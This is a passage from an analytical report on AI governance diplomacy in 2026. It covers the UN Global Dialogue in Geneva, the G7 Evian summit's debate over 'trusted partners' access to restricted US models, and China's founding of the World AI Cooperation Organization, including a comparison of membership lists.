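El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first meeting on AI governance for the whole UN membership. All 193 states could take part, and more than 170 did, with over 4,200 participants, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

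The United States attended despite its objections, but at a fairly junior level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the G20 Interfaith Forum's (2026) summary, Strickland's message was that AI is creating a transformative new industry with large benefits if people adopt it widely.

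China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" and for a focus on capacity-building. Jia also said that countries have a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That remark concerns pressure, probably from Washington, on countries that buy AI, and has little to do with who wrote the Hiroshima code. In the same speech, Jia promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative and invited countries to China's AI conference in Shanghai.

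The preparations for Geneva offer some support for critics who think the UN favours governments. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues write that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is also China's preferred subject, so a forum where governments decide is likely to suit Beijing better than one where companies, researchers and campaigners have an equal say. Still, governments of countries with few data centres or AI specialists can reasonably rank it first without any prompting from China.

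The UN process has so far produced discussion and a scientific report, but no rules. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the report because they feared politicising it. At a discussion among policy specialists later in July, some participants called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for Global South governments to influence the direction of AI governance, while others thought it had been too abstract. The advisory body had proposed two meetings a year, but the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The G7's 11 actions give AI developers more detailed guidance than anything the Dialogue has produced.

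### What developing countries say

Governments outside the G7 and China described their own concerns at the General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements, some of which are close to China's position.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made the clearest case for universal participation, saying that because AI will affect every state, it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". China makes the same basic argument for the UN. The argument counts against the Hiroshima code, which the G7 finished before inviting others to support it, and against China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing also announced as a finished text.

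South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for something similar for Africa, which he said "must have a stake in shaping the rules". But he also connected AI to Africa's critical minerals and wanted more of the processing and technological development to happen there. That demand applies to every country that buys the minerals unprocessed, including China.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took recent calls to slow frontier AI development seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", by which a few countries or companies would control access. China made much the same complaint about technological monopolies in 2023. But China has leading AI companies of its own, so it could be one of the gatekeepers if the largest AI powers agreed on limits among themselves.

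India and Nigeria were less concerned with who writes international rules. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them for its own goals. His argument could justify keeping out Chinese systems as easily as American ones, although Beijing also talks about sovereignty. India also plans AI partnerships with the Global South, where it would compete with China. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, objected to excessive caution: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." His position is as close to the American message in Geneva as to anything China has said about exclusion.

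India and Nigeria were in the Friends Group by October 2025, while Barbados, Pakistan and South Africa were not on the list. The three governments outside the group were the ones that complained about rule-making or access. Five countries are too few to show that joining the group resolves the complaint, and governments less interested in the issue may simply have been more willing to join. None of the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote from the five mentions the Hiroshima process. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, presented it to the Assembly as an example of existing international rules.

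Civil society groups from the Global South have been more direct about China. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which the Forum and the Global South Alliance wrote for the Geneva meeting, blames "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI while poorer countries supply the labour, minerals, land and energy. But the two countries are far from equal. According to the UN panel's figures, reported by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else, including the other six members of the G7.

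## The Evian summit and the Shanghai AI organisation in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the argument over who writes voluntary AI rules widened to include who may use the best models. G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June and discussed which foreign countries and companies should have access to advanced American AI. A month later, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

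### Trusted partners

The dispute over access began on 12 June, three days before the summit, when President Trump, citing national security, ordered the US company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its most advanced models. Anthropic responded by disabling two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. It had developed Mythos to find flaws in computer code, which helps defenders repair their systems but could also help attackers break in. According to the Reuters report *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), selected organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos before the order, including some that run health, power and water services.

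At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised the matter with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models. Rose and colleagues, who relied on three unnamed diplomats, write that wider access would help G7 countries build cyber defences against rivals such as China. But the immediate problem was that Trump's order had shut out Canadians and Germans along with everyone else.

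On 17 June the leaders discussed AI over lunch with about a dozen technology executives. France had not invited China to the summit, but it had made Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea partner countries for the year, and their leaders joined the lunch. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, says France also included the five in preparatory work, and calls the result a club "still limited in membership, yet expanded in reach". But in October the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI without the five.

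The G7 leaders put little about frontier AI in writing. In one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities, and a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, but Brazil and India are not listed as supporters. The statement does not mention trusted partners, and none of the leaders' summit texts refers to the Hiroshima process.

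At the close, President Macron said the leaders had agreed to a larger project, a platform on which "a number of democracies" would set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would finalise the platform in September (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). The trusted-partners scheme was still only under discussion, according to the Reuters report *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

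Progress since then has been slow. *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international AI safety organisation. Akinai reports that a month later the ministers were still treating a high-level expert group as one option.

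### Whether the aim was to keep China out

Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) makes the strongest claim that the G7 meant to exclude China. It reports that leaders and executives agreed that the West should jointly rein in the most capable models "to keep China at bay". Politico relied on interviews with, and readouts from, five people who attended the lunch, one of whom shared notes that mentioned China several times. The clearest statement on the record is from Victor Riparbelli, who heads the British company Synthesia and does not speak for a government. He wanted G7 countries and their allies to win the AI race and not let "autocratic countries take the winning position".

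Unnamed diplomats similarly suggested to The National (2026) setting up trusted partners to exchange innovations "if you don't want China to catch up on US and European tech". At the lunch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed coordinated limits on chip exports to China, according to Quartz (2026).

The official language is more guarded. The leaders did not name China in their statement, and Macron spoke of stopping frontier models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". He did name China elsewhere in the speech, when he criticised it for industrial overcapacity. He also described a video conference on 11 June at which the G7 and its partners had discussed economic imbalances with China. France was therefore willing to include China in talks on trade but not in those on frontier AI.

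Some participants described keeping China behind as an aim, but the leaders did not adopt it in writing. The participants' accounts are still better evidence of intent than anything critics had about the Hiroshima code in 2023. However, they concern access to models and cannot show why the G7 wrote that code without China.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that Evian produced a framework that "excludes China altogether" and left open whether it could claim universal legitimacy. Macron offered his platform only to democracies and did not claim universal legitimacy for it. He used the term broadly, describing the G7's partner countries, including Egypt, as democracies.

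### Why access matters more than drafting

A Chinese laboratory can follow all 11 actions in the Code of Conduct without having helped write it, but a water company that loses access to Mythos cannot use a published document in its place. The company's attackers may also have tools just as good as Mythos. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026), Macron argued on these grounds that Europe should not go without models that strengthen its cyber defences.

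Within a week of the order that cut off European access, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the Americans that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and said that the new technologies "should be available for all countries", a position closer to Beijing's than to limiting access to a list of trusted partners.

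The United States issued the order, and the other six G7 members were trying to soften it, so "Western club" poorly describes who was excluding whom. But if the scheme had gone ahead, those six would probably have been among the first countries admitted and would have gained from a distinction that left others out. The US government already has what MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models.

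OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters after the lunch that he hoped shared standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. If countries had to accept the standards to get the models, a government with no part in the drafting would lose much more than it does under the Hiroshima code. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, had a similar worry about Washington, telling Politico that owning and enforcing the standards was a way to become "unassailable" in other countries.

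China would probably suffer less from such a system than countries with no leading AI companies. Those countries can download many Chinese models cheaply or free, which gives them an alternative as long as Beijing permits it. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a Stanford collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models too.

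### China's answer on 17 June

On the last day of the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. He spoke in Beijing at the launch of a government white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*, in which China criticises trade wars and supports developing economies. Zhao Haibing, vice chair of China's main economic planning agency, attacked "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development", according to another Quartz (2026) report. Xi had similarly objected to "exclusive groups" in his 2023 initiative.

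The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) calls the timing deliberate. The date may have been, but the press conference began at 10 a.m. in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). That was 4 a.m. in Evian, hours before the AI lunch. Zhao could have read the first reports about trusted partners, which had appeared the day before, but a white paper takes more than a day to prepare. The Next Web also writes that nobody consulted the Global South about the scheme. Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were at the summit, although it is unclear whether they took part in the talks with Lutnick.

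### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xi had promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

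The day after the first signing, Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). According to Ng and Chan, he said AI should not be a "solo performance by any single country" and objected to "overstretching" national security. He also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and access to a Chinese weather-warning tool for 30 countries. If China divided the training places equally among the other 36 WAICO members, each would get about 28 a year.

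The three questions about the Hiroshima process also apply to WAICO. One is who drafted the text. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and announced the text, and neither its foreign ministry nor Xinhua names any other government that helped write the text in their accounts of the signing. The eight countries that signed in late July accepted a finished agreement, as members of the Friends Group did with the G7 code.

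WAICO's membership is far more open than the G7's. Any state may join, according to SESEC's summary of the agreement, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. WAICO's priorities are to help members build AI skills, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and support the UN's work.

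Governments outside WAICO lose little so far. SESEC describes no power for WAICO to make binding rules, inspect companies or punish members, and the organisation was still settling its leadership in August. Xi offered the training to developing countries in general, not just to members. Outsiders would lose more if the Council began to write technical standards and its members then required suppliers to meet them.

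China's control over the organisation will largely depend on how the Council votes and who funds it, but SESEC reports neither. The other members could outvote China if each has one vote, but China will have influence under any voting rule if it provides most of the money.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's argument for the United Nations. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Guterres nonetheless supported it, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. A body that any state can join answers that concern better than a closed one, but WAICO's 37 members are about a fifth of the 193 states in the General Assembly.

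### Two lists compared

The table compares SESEC's list of WAICO's members in August 2026 with the Friends Group's list of October 2025, the latest of the group's lists broken down by region above. Like SESEC, it counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | WAICO | Friends Group | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| Africa | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 5 | 0 |
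| Europe | 3 | 31 | 1 |
| Canada and the United States | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Oceania | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 57 | 8 |

The eight countries on both lists are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Vietnam. The Friends Group had gained 12 more countries by August 2026, so the current overlap could be between eight and 20 if no country has left.

Reports differ on how many African members WAICO has because they were published at different times. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives ten, the correct number of African founders, and three more African countries signed two weeks later. WAICO's 13 African members are more than four times as many as the Friends Group had in October 2025. But 39 of Africa's 54 states were in neither group, so WAICO has not solved the problem of absence that the UN's experts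 measured in 2024.

WAICO's members are mostly developing countries, and none belong to the G7 or the European Union. According to a Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC, the 37 members cover nearly half the world's land and population, but China's 1.4 billion people make up a large part of that population.

### Countries that work with both sides

Six of the eight countries on both lists are in Southeast Asia, where governments have long tried to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. Kenya has gone furthest in working with both sides. It is in the Friends Group, was a G7 partner at Evian, supported the leaders' economic statement there, and became a founding member of WAICO a month later. Brazil observed the Friends Group's meeting in March, attended the Evian summit, and is also a founding member of WAICO.

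Kazakhstan made a similar choice about supply chains. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Three weeks later it signed WAICO's agreement, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica's declaration. The declaration is not binding, so joining Pax Silica did not prevent Kazakhstan from joining WAICO.

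George Chen of The Asia Group, a US consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. But Li proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, so the original proposal cannot have been a response to it. Their purposes also differ, as Pax Silica is mainly about secure supplies and WAICO about training and cooperation.

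Some US partners also want freedom to make their own choices. An Emirati official in Washington for the Pax Silica summit told Axios that his country sought "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). He thought it was too early to say how decisions such as the Anthropic order would affect the spread of American technology. The United States itself agreed in May to hold a bilateral dialogue with China on AI, outside the G7.

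### Western doubts and the members' case

Western specialists mostly see WAICO as a way for China to win influence and customers. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a "pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning Chinese chips, models and software. She says China has had little success with technology-governance organisations before, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most because poorer countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not make. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before judging that WAICO had real momentum, but most of the eight that joined in late July resembled the founders.

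Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Beijing's language about diversity and equality is meant for developing countries, not for officials in Washington. Costigan doubts that China would put those promises ahead of its political interests, and says, as an example, that Beijing would be unlikely to support Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian think tank, is harsher. It calls China's diplomacy "largely self-serving" and warns that Beijing wants to export rules that ignore human rights. It quotes Henry Gao, a Singapore-based law professor, who says that China calls for openness because it still needs foreign models, chips and talent. The article cites as a precedent a treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and few countries supported. WAICO has already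 attracted more support, with 37 signatures in about two weeks, though its members seem to have promised much less than a weapons treaty would require.

An offer made out of self-interest can still be useful to those who accept it. An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web said that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills, while portraying itself as a voice for those left behind. Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a less partisan case at the Shanghai conference. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xue asked international organisations to make national systems work together and called for more cooperation between the Global South and the Global North.

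Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the same conference that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. He said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. Mongolia was not among WAICO's 37 members.
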